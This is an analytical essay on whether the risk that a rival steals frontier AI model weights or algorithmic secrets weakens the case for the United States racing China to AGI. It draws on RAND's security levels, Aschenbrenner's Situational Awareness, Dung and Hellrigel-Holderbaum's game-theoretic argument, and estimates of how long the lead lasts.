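# Does the Risk of Model Theft Undermine the Case for Racing Ahead in AI?

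## The race, the lead and what could be stolen

American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the world's strongest AI models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow some months behind. Many politicians, executives and researchers in the United States think the country should keep developing AI as fast as it can to stay ahead. Theft is a weak point in this policy, because a finished AI model is a file, and a rival who copies the file has the model. People who agree about the danger of theft draw opposite conclusions about whether racing ahead makes sense.

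### Racing and leading

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing by motive. An actor races if its decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. By AGI they mean AI agents that pursue complex goals on their own over long periods and match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, though they allow that a race could aim at another sufficiently powerful capability. A racing actor avoids whatever would slow its own work, including voluntary limits, and tries to slow its competitors. A government that wants quick progress because AI raises productivity is not racing, since productivity growth is not a goal that one country can reach first.

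A lead is the time, in months, that a rival would need to match what the leader can do today. Nobody can observe that directly, so analysts measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. That gap predicts how long the rival will need only if the rival keeps advancing by the means it has used so far, and a theft would break that pattern.

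Some people want a lead so that they can use part of it to slow down, test models or do safety work while still staying ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead the projects of authoritarian states, chiefly China's, because if they slow down more, the projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. The GovAI researcher Zilan Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that none of the people Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead would be far enough.

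Both states and companies talk about keeping a lead in AI. The state is in practice the United States, which wants to stay ahead of China. The company believes it is more careful than its competitors and wants to be at the frontier so that careless firms are not. For the state, the likely thief is also the feared rival, so a theft shortens the lead it cares about. The company's nearest competitor may be another San Francisco firm that isn't trying to steal its model. A foreign theft would leave the company's lead over that firm roughly unchanged, but it would add a new competitor that has the model and need not keep any of the company's precautions.

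A laboratory and its country also have different interests when security measures slow research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who set out the racing view in his 2024 essays Situational Awareness, describes this as a tragedy of the commons. A measure that slows one laboratory by 10% may put it at a disadvantage to other laboratories. The country still gains if every laboratory accepts the slowdown, because a lead that grows at 90% of full speed is worth more than one lost entirely to leaks.

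### The case for racing in four assumptions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they first reconstruct the argument for it, and they find four assumptions underneath:

1. Building AGI, or something comparably powerful, is technically feasible soon.
2. An actor that controls such a system while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority great enough to let it dominate all rivals.
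3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing, or probably will.

The evidence is consistent with the assumption about feasibility but does not settle it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Automated AI research matters a good deal to the racing view because, if each generation of systems helps to build the next, a small head start could quickly grow into a large one.

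AGI is supposed to produce a strategic advantage by automating most labour. Large groups of AI systems then speed up science and industry, and the resulting economic and technological superiority leads to military superiority. The common fear is that an authoritarian state would use that superiority to dominate the world permanently. Strictly speaking, this is an argument from national self-interest. To argue that the United States *morally* ought to race, one must also claim that an American victory would be much better for the world than a Chinese one.

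American officials often talk as though it were settled that others are racing. The White House's AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun.

If all four assumptions hold, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with the payoffs below. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

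| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both countries race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Theft affects the payoffs of 4 and 0, because they depend on the winner having the system and the loser lacking it, which is no longer the case if the loser can copy the winner's model.

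### What a rival can take

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good. Once training ends, the weights contain most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, or train it further.

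According to RAND, the thief still needs the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and compute (the computing power to train and run models). A capable thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Running a model takes far less compute than training one. RAND put the cost of running one in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or less than five dollars for about 750,000 words of output. Compute is therefore hardly an obstacle for a criminal group that wants one copy of a model.

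A state that steals a model may want to use it throughout its economy and army, or to run thousands of copies doing AI research day and night, but the number of chips it owns limits how much it can do. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a United Nations figure from July 2026 that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio for AI computing power at roughly sixteen to one, a count not restricted to the largest machines. On either estimate, a Chinese laboratory with a stolen American model could probably run far fewer copies than the owner. This qualifies the scenario Aschenbrenner fears most, in which China steals the weights of an automated AI researcher and immediately begins to automate its own AI research. He thinks stealing an older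 model such as GPT-4, without the methods behind it, would do little for China.

Those methods, known as algorithmic secrets, are the second target. They are unpublished ways of building better models with the same compute, such as a new architecture, a technique for cleaning training data or a recipe for improving a model after its main training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, contrasts the two kinds of theft. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method provides no working model but can be applied to one generation of models after another.

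Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year (2 to the power 12/8), so a laboratory that stole a year's worth of methods would gain as much as if it had nearly tripled its stock of chips. Aschenbrenner's estimate is higher. He thinks that stealing the secrets of American laboratories would help China as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. At the historical rate, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. But that rate describes the whole field in a period when researchers published most of what they found, so it shows how much better methods help in general, not how much any one company now keeps secret. Aschenbrenner argues that the leading laboratories have stopped publishing, and that what they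 keep back will therefore matter more and more.

A training recipe is useful only to an actor with enough chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although a weaker thief could sell it to a stronger one. Some methods also lose their value within a few weeks, when another laboratory discovers them independently.

Secrets, however, are much easier to steal than weights. A leading model's weights fill terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, whereas an important idea can be explained in a short conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that some of the most valuable secrets could leak through an overheard phone call. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two recent criminal cases in the United States. In January, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In early October, police arrested an OpenAI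 engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. If the allegation is true, the recorder could have picked up discussion of methods, though not a model's weights.

In distillation, a rival puts many questions to a model through ordinary customer access and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers part of the original's ability without a break-in. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the American cyber-defence agency CISA issued a joint warning about the practice, which Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes as capturing a model's outputs and reasoning to train a different one. The agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according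 to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

A rival that uses distillation still needs some compute to train its own model, and it can collect answers only from systems that the developer offers to customers, not from those the developer keeps for its own research. Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that distillation alone could eliminate a substantial part of a developer's lead.

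### RAND's five security levels

Calling a company "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND's 2024 report therefore sorts attackers into five classes by how many people and how much time and money they have, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at SL3, for instance, can probably defeat attackers of the third class and any weaker ones.

| Level | Resources of the attacker | Example |
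|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation |
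| SL5 | A thousand experts, years of work, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | One of the few operations that a leading state most wants to succeed |

The difference between the last two rows matters most for the argument about racing. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. If a model could decide which country dominates the others, its weights would surely be among those targets. Hardened security, the kind that would stop a capable state's priority operations, therefore means SL5 or close to it.

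RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 it also wants the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world except where customers are using the model. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve, and a first attempt at detailed requirements, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a general belief that AI companies are at level 2 or 3.

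A single security level per company can mislead, because a company may protect its model weights and its algorithmic secrets differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a separate five-level scale for algorithmic secrets. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Its current model would then be well defended against theft, but the knowledge needed to build its next one would be poorly defended.

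Both camps expect a determined state to try to steal all of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer that if a rival can steal the leader's models, the leader is unlikely to get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, which removes much of the reason to race. Aschenbrenner also fears theft, but he wants the United States to race and secure its laboratories at the same time, because he thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety and a lead of one or two months would leave none.

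## The case that theft defeats the purpose of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss theft in a few sentences, as one of several reasons to doubt that the winner of a race would dominate anyone. The argument has four premises when written out in full, and someone could reject any one of them, accept the rest, and still favour racing.

| | Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing is worth its risks only if it produces a large lead | What a lead is for and whether slowing down forfeits it |
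| 2 | A capable rival can steal the leader's models | Whether AI developers can be secured against a determined state |
| 3 | A stolen model removes most of the lead | How much of a lead survives a theft |
| 4 | The leader cannot prevent the theft in time | The case for racing with hardened security; Whether AI developers can be secured against a determined state |

If all four hold, a country that races takes on extra danger and gains little. "In time" means before anyone builds the system that is worth racing for. A laboratory that becomes secure a year after a rival has copied that system protects only its later models.

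### How large the lead must be

Advocates of racing think a country that controls AGI can dominate rivals who lack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the capability levels of AI systems 1, 2, 3 and so on. Advocates seem to assume that at some level the leader dominates everyone below it, even a rival one level down. Progress may be smoother than that, and a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, being first matters much less than being far ahead.

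History gives this some support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies changed armies and thought it rather unlikely that AI would quickly produce military dominance. On that view, an army still needs large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast a country can build them. Mateusz, in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that even a great advantage often fails to bring success. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. The comparison is loose, because a country that wants to stop a rival's AI programme does not have to govern the rival afterwards. But Mateusz thinks advocates of racing want American values to prevail in the long run, which is much harder than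 stopping a programme.

The main objection is that automated AI research could turn a head start of weeks into a gap of many levels before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that domination requires a person or government to stay in control, and that very fast progress makes losing control more likely. This is a reason to fear winning, but it does not show that the gap would stay small, and they call it an open question whether anyone could build a large lead. So someone who expects AI research to accelerate this sharply can agree with them about theft and still think a short lead at the right moment would decide the race.

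### What the thief needs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that, with the security laboratories had in July 2025, nobody could prevent a state from stealing models. They based this partly on RAND's 2024 report, and think it very unlikely that any fix taking a few months would bring AI companies up to security level 4 or 5. They conclude that competitors can always catch up by stealing the weights, "provided they are also sufficiently skilled at using and further improving the model".

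A thief that wants to keep up with the leader needs the skill to improve a stolen model as well as the chips to run it, because the leader keeps working. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead when the thief copies its best model and closes the gap. If the thief can only run that model, the leader will be twelve months ahead again a year later, and the thief will have to steal again. If the thief can improve the model as fast as the leader can, the gap stays closed. A single theft therefore removes the lead for good only when the thief is already nearly as good at AI research as the leader.

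More rivals may be able to use a stolen model in future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI systems could supply some of the expertise rivals lack, including how to host the model.

There is little evidence that such thefts happen. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened, because an intelligence service that had copied a model would keep quiet and the owner might not know. The claim that nobody can prevent theft is likewise based on a judgement about the strength of defences, not on a record of thefts.

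Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their considerations is conclusive. Developers might use AI to improve their security enough to keep out even a state. That depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which nobody knows yet. They add that this balance matters especially between great powers, because neither side can simply outspend the other.

### Leads that shrink without a break-in

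A rival may not need to steal anything to catch up. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticizes what he calls the durable lead assumption, the belief that a burst of speed can produce a lasting technological lead. He is arguing against dropping safety rules to go faster, but any country that races to gain a lasting lead relies on the same assumption.

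He gives several reasons why leads in AI fade. Computation becomes cheaper very quickly. The price of running a model of fixed ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, and the cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. A follower can therefore reach last year's frontier for a fraction of what the leader spent. Research also spreads. Developers released about two thirds of the large general models of 2023 openly, and after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, others soon built a family of models on it. An intruder also took details of OpenAI's internal work that year. Finally, researchers change jobs, and contracts that protect specific secrets do not stop them from taking general know-how with them. By 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had taken their first degree in China.

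The newest of Abiri's measurements of the gap is some twenty months old. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. This happened even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. But a gap on a test also shrinks when the best models approach full marks, even if the distance between their developers does not. The more recent 80,000 Hours estimate of about half a year suggests that the gap has not closed completely, though it fits Abiri's more general claim that advantages in AI last for months.

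By his argument, leads fade because computation gets cheaper and engineers change jobs, so a laboratory with perfect defences would still lose its lead, only more slowly. But if Aschenbrenner is right that the leading laboratories have stopped publishing, some of the ways rivals can catch up without theft are narrowing. As they narrow, the size of the lead depends more on theft.

Abiri also concedes that giving up safety rules for a single year of superiority "might prove rational" if that year brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. He thinks it would not, but that depends on what a country could do in a year, so measuring how fast leads fade would not show whether he is right.

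### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern accepts that the United States could well reach AGI before China, by a year or two at most, and notes that winning is easy when only one side is racing. But every other country would then learn that AGI is possible and, increasingly, how to build it, and would have an urgent reason to "borrow/steal/imitate" the first one. Gwern asks what the winner would do with that lead.

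Gwern lists several things the United States could do. It could try to wreck Chinese AI programmes by hacking, or ask the United Nations to ban rival systems and approve air strikes to enforce the ban. It could share or license its own system to buy China off. It could also do nothing and enjoy economic growth of 10% or more until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern wants advocates to say which of these they expect a real government to choose, and why that government would not settle for something easier.

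Gwern draws a comparison with the atomic bomb. Once the United States had it, the Soviet Union was certain to want one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once. Gwern thinks this could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, "whatever its other problems", but that nobody was ever going to do it. Mateusz supports the comparison by noting that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s to keep its nuclear advantage. He doubts that hacking would be much easier. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, took several years to prepare, and much of the work was intelligence-gathering that would be hard to automate with AI. China also has far more and better-trained technical staff than Iran had.

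Gwern's question applies even without theft, because imitation alone would end the winner's year-long lead. Theft would end it sooner. Better security would extend the lead, but the winner would still need a plan for using it.

At least one advocate, Amodei, does have a plan. Mateusz points to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposes that a coalition of democracies use even a temporary lead to gain military superiority, offer the benefits of AI to countries that join, and deny chips to those that do not. Mateusz expects China to stop depending on foreign chips eventually. Until then, this plan would survive a theft better than one that depends on exclusive access to the technology, because stealing the weights does not give the thief any chips.

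### What racing adds to the danger

A small benefit could still justify racing if racing had no downsides, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the downsides are large. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, systems at each level of ability are the best available for half as long. Researchers then have half the time to study them, and to use them for safety work, before stronger ones replace them. Advocates of racing reply that safety research needs powerful models to study, so slowing down would slow the research too. This is a fair point about technical problems, but legislatures and treaty negotiators also need time, and better models do little to speed up their work.

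War is another danger, and theft does not remove it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, but argues that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. A government cannot be sure that its spies will succeed, so if it believes a rival is about to dominate it, it may attack, even if it would have stolen the model a month later.

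In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three laboratories as AI advances from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and treats as the upper end of a range. The results therefore show how much speed could matter if the danger is high, but they don't estimate how high it is.

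Theft also adds a danger of its own because thieves, as Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, face none of the pressures from reputation, law and customers that restrain the developer. If the leader builds a dangerous system a year earlier than it otherwise would, the thief probably gets it earlier too.

### Three different conclusions

People draw different conclusions from the same premises about theft. Some conclude only that racing is worth less than its advocates claim. The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if the loser can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner does not keep its lead for long, so winning is worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum account for their doubts about domination, including the risk of theft, by lowering the payoff to a country that races alone from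 4 to 3, which is also its payoff if both countries hold back. The conclusion that racing is worth less requires only a fair chance of theft and some loss when theft happens, and someone who accepts it can still choose to race.

Others conclude that a country should not race until its developers are secure. This also assumes that waiting would do less harm than theft, which depends on how long the wait is. A few months might be tolerable, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think strong security would take longer. If it takes several years, a rival with its own programme could overtake the leader in the meantime. If it is impossible, the country would never race. Aschenbrenner rejects waiting and wants security built during the race.

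To conclude that a country should not race, the strongest conclusion, one has to show both that the remaining benefit of racing is smaller than the added danger and that a country that holds back does not end up worse off. Theft is relevant to the size of the benefit, but by itself it is almost no evidence of what happens to a country that holds back.

All three are claims about what a country ought to do, but a smaller payoff may not change what anyone does. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms and find that, above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. If that is right, the race could continue even if theft took away most of the prize.

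In Gan's model, by contrast, the contest does end if every laboratory publishes its findings at once, because all of them then work from the same frontier and nobody can get ahead. Each laboratory's research also makes the others' systems more dangerous, so each bears the whole risk it creates, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Perfect, instant copying would have a similar effect on the leader's incentives. Real theft differs because it takes time, the thief publishes nothing in return, and two governments are competing for more than the commercial prize in Gan's model. The delay is important. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another formal model, firms agree to hold a slower pace, but each sees its rival's private progress only after a lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is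 to break the agreement. By the same reasoning, a leader that expects a theft within a week has much less reason to race than one that expects it in a year.

### The loss from falling behind

The argument so far is that theft reduces what the leader gains from racing. The leader might also race because it fears being second, and whether theft affects that fear depends on where the rival's progress comes from.

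If a rival only copies the leader's models, it has nothing new to steal once the leader stops advancing, so it stops too. Racing against such a rival is self-defeating because the leader's advances are the source of the rival's progress. But if the rival has its own programme, it catches up with and then passes a leader that stops, however poor the leader's security is.

China seems to rely partly on theft and partly on its own programme. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, some observers call China's strategy "fast follow". Under this strategy, China spends ten years catching up with American chip production, and meanwhile uses smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep its models one to two years behind America's instead of four to five. If those figures are roughly right, theft and smuggling shorten China's lag by about three years,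 but it would still have its own programme without them.

This is awkward for the argument from theft because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it holds only if the thief can improve what it steals. A rival that can do this well can probably also build strong models without stealing them, given more time. So theft does most to undermine a country's lead over the rivals it would least like to fall behind.

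Some invented numbers illustrate how the two effects combine. Suppose a large and lasting lead is worth 10, and there is an 80% chance that a thief removes it. The expected gain from racing is then 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the added danger amounts to a loss of 6, a country whose rival is holding back should not race. Now suppose the rival races regardless, and the country avoids an expected loss of 10 by racing too. Theft does not reduce this second benefit, so racing is worth 2 + 10 = 12, which exceeds the danger of 6.

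But the loss would shrink if the country could steal the rival's models in turn. If it had an 80% chance of success, the loss from holding back would fall from 10 to 2, and racing would be worth 4, less than the danger. If theft prevents an American lead from being decisive, it should do something similar to a Chinese one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to saying this in a footnote, where they write that losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror" if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, since the losers may catch up in time. Yet when they lower the payoff of a country that races alone, they leave the payoff of the country it outruns at 0. The point is more reassuring if Chinese laboratories protect their models poorly and if American laboratories, after holding back, could still make good use of stolen models.

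Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do discuss a rival that races whatever other countries do. They consider the objection that most of the dangers of a race then exist anyway, so a country that joins in adds little risk and greatly reduces the chance that the rival dominates it. They "do not take a stand" on whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will. Under their payoffs, a country facing a racing opponent does better by racing, which gets it 1, than by holding back, which gets it 0. But they remain unsure, chiefly because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, and their payoffs do not reflect this.

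They set the case aside as unrealistic. No actor is guaranteed to race, and a country that races may persuade its opponent that it must race too. A country that holds back can still use deterrence or cooperation to keep its opponent from racing. In 2025 they had doubted that a race was under way because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

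A government, though, has to decide on probabilities rather than certainties. With the invented numbers above, and no stealing back, racing is the better choice once the chance that the rival races regardless exceeds 40%, because 2 + 0.4 × 10 equals the danger of 6. The case for racing therefore depends on how much the rival's effort responds to one's own. In Gan's model, when one laboratory adopts the slower pace on its own, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way, and their response depends on how the prize is divided.

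## The case for racing with hardened security

Aschenbrenner accepts most of what opponents of racing say about theft. In the security essay of Situational Awareness, he writes that the trillions of dollars America will invest in AI will not matter if China can steal the finished model or the methods behind it. He argues that if the course he saw in 2024 continued, the leading Chinese AGI laboratories would in effect be those in San Francisco and London. He concludes that the United States should lock down those laboratories and keep building as fast as it can.

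Aschenbrenner wants to keep building because he expects superintelligence to decide wars. In the China essay of Situational Awareness, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, when its military technology was twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and lost the ground war in 100 hours, with at least 20,000 dead against the coalition's 292. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He also thinks China has a clear way to compete, by building more computing capacity than the United States and stealing the algorithms. He wants stronger security to prevent that theft.

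### Two targets on two timetables

Aschenbrenner wanted the strictest protection for algorithmic secrets years before model weights would need it. Stolen weights become truly dangerous once a model can do AI research by itself, which he thought might be three or four years away, but researchers discover the methods for building such a model earlier. In 2024 the laboratories were already looking for ways to keep improving models after the supply of text on the internet ran out.

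Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb to show that keeping a single measurement secret can matter years before there is a weapon to steal. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then got the same measurement wrong. With no published figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it.

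Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that nobody could undo the damage. That period ended in 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, whereas 80,000 Hours puts the gap at about half a year. Leaks could explain the difference, but so could distillation, smuggled chips or good Chinese engineering (DeepSeek is known for getting a lot out of few chips). Aschenbrenner also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed in 2024 that China was downloading every American laboratory's research and code each night. If Andreessen was right, two years of almost complete theft still left China some months behind, which counts against the view that theft closes the gap at once.

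The deadline for securing model weights is later, but the work takes longer. Aschenbrenner thinks that protecting them against a determined state requires new hardware and a radically different design for computing clusters, with several rounds of building and testing, and that this probably takes many years. In 2024 Google DeepMind's safety framework had security levels from 0 to 4. A company would need level 4 to have even a chance against the priority operations of the most capable states, and by Aschenbrenner's account DeepMind admitted to being at level 0. If AGI was three or four years away and the protection took about as long, the work had to start immediately.

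### Why he wants the government involved

Aschenbrenner thinks companies could deal with ordinary industrial espionage on their own. He points out that quantitative trading firms keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He believes only dozens of people need to know the details of an AI breakthrough, which is few enough for a company to vet and watch. He also thought China's leaders had not yet grasped what AGI would mean, so the laboratories only needed to improve their security faster than Chinese espionage improved.

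He doesn't think companies could protect their models once AI became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. An unnamed security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it wanted them above all else. Getting the chance of theft below 10% would require more or less a government project. A government can threaten leakers with prison and guard a data centre like a military base, and its agencies know how other states attack.

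Aschenbrenner proposes severe security measures. All data centres would be cut off from outside networks, even those that only run finished models, because a thief could copy the weights from there too. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material and give up some of their freedom to leave the job. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. In the *IV. The Project* section of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that security alone is reason enough for a government AGI project, which he expected to be under way by 2027 or 2028.

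The evidence that a government could do this is thin. The single-digit figure is one anonymous person's estimate. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's security record is imperfect, and he lists the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the American government among the past successes of foreign spies. For his argument, though, it is enough that the government would do much better than companies.

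### What security costs

One objection is that strict security would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner answers that 90% of full speed with the secrets kept beats full speed with everything stolen. A hypothetical example shows how strong this answer is. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead. At full speed it makes 12 months of progress a year, while its rival makes 10 on its own. The table gives the lead after two years, in months of work at the leader's full speed.

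| The leader's situation | Lead after two years |
|---|---|
| Full speed, nothing stolen | 10 months |
| Full speed, everything stolen | 0 |
| 90% speed, nothing stolen | 7.6 months |
| 70% speed, nothing stolen | 2.8 months |

Hardened security is clearly the better choice if it slows the leader by 10%, and still the better choice at 30%. A slowdown reduces only what the leader adds to its lead each year, whereas complete theft also removes its initial six-month lead.

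But this comparison assumes that a leader without strong security loses its whole lead. America has so far kept a lead of about half a year despite the poor security Aschenbrenner complains about. If it would keep a six-month lead without hardening, a 10% slowdown is still worth accepting in this example, but a 30% slowdown is not. Aschenbrenner can reply that China has not yet tried its hardest, so the past is a poor guide. The size of the slowdown then matters, and he doesn't estimate it. His 10% is only an illustration, and the full list of measures, which includes sealed rooms and separate teams, could easily slow work by more.

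Companies would also gain little from accepting the slowdown, which is the tragedy of the commons Aschenbrenner describes. The small gaps between laboratories make the problem worse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A thief who can't get into the best-defended laboratory could therefore steal a model only a few months older from the worst-defended one. A company that hardens alone would bear the full slowdown and deny the thief only those few months.

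This is a good reason for the government to make every laboratory harden its security at the same time, but a law that sets the same standard for everyone would achieve that without the government building AGI itself. Only the other half of Aschenbrenner's case, that companies can't keep out a state, requires something like a government project.

He also expects the government to impose a lockdown sooner or later, and thinks that suddenly introducing extreme measures just before superintelligence would slow research far more than having companies tighten security year by year.

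### Staying ahead without security

Aschenbrenner thinks it is far too risky to rely on the argument, made by others, that the United States can lose its secrets and still win by being faster in other ways. If theft only brought China level, China might still win, because he expects it to power very large data centres more easily and to be less cautious. Even if the United States stayed slightly ahead, it would have no time to spare for safety. Russia, Iran and North Korea could also steal the same files, and staying ahead of North Korea would be little protection if it could use a stolen model to design biological weapons.

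Aschenbrenner's forecast about computing power has fared badly so far. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that puts the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic campaigns for chip export controls, so it has a reason to cite such numbers, and they leave out the chips China smuggles in or rents abroad. But Aschenbrenner himself said that how many chips China could make was a critical open question. If the number stays small, China would not match the United States even with equally good models.

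Aschenbrenner considers a lead of one or two years a reasonable safety margin and a lead of one or two months hopeless. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months. That range falls mostly between Aschenbrenner's two cases, so his reply does not settle whether the United States could safely lose part of its present lead.

### The choice facing an unprepared leader

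Aschenbrenner describes the choice the United States would face if AGI were close and the necessary security were still years away. It could press ahead and, in his words, "directly deliver superintelligence to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), or it could wait until a crash security programme was complete and risk losing its lead. He does not say which he would choose.

Aschenbrenner agrees with opponents of racing that racing with poor security is a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that theft makes a large lead unlikely. Aschenbrenner says that if China stole an automated AI researcher, any American lead would vanish, and he describes a race in which both sides take enormous risks. In the later essay, he writes that "we might as well give up" if America cannot prevent the instant theft of superintelligence weights.

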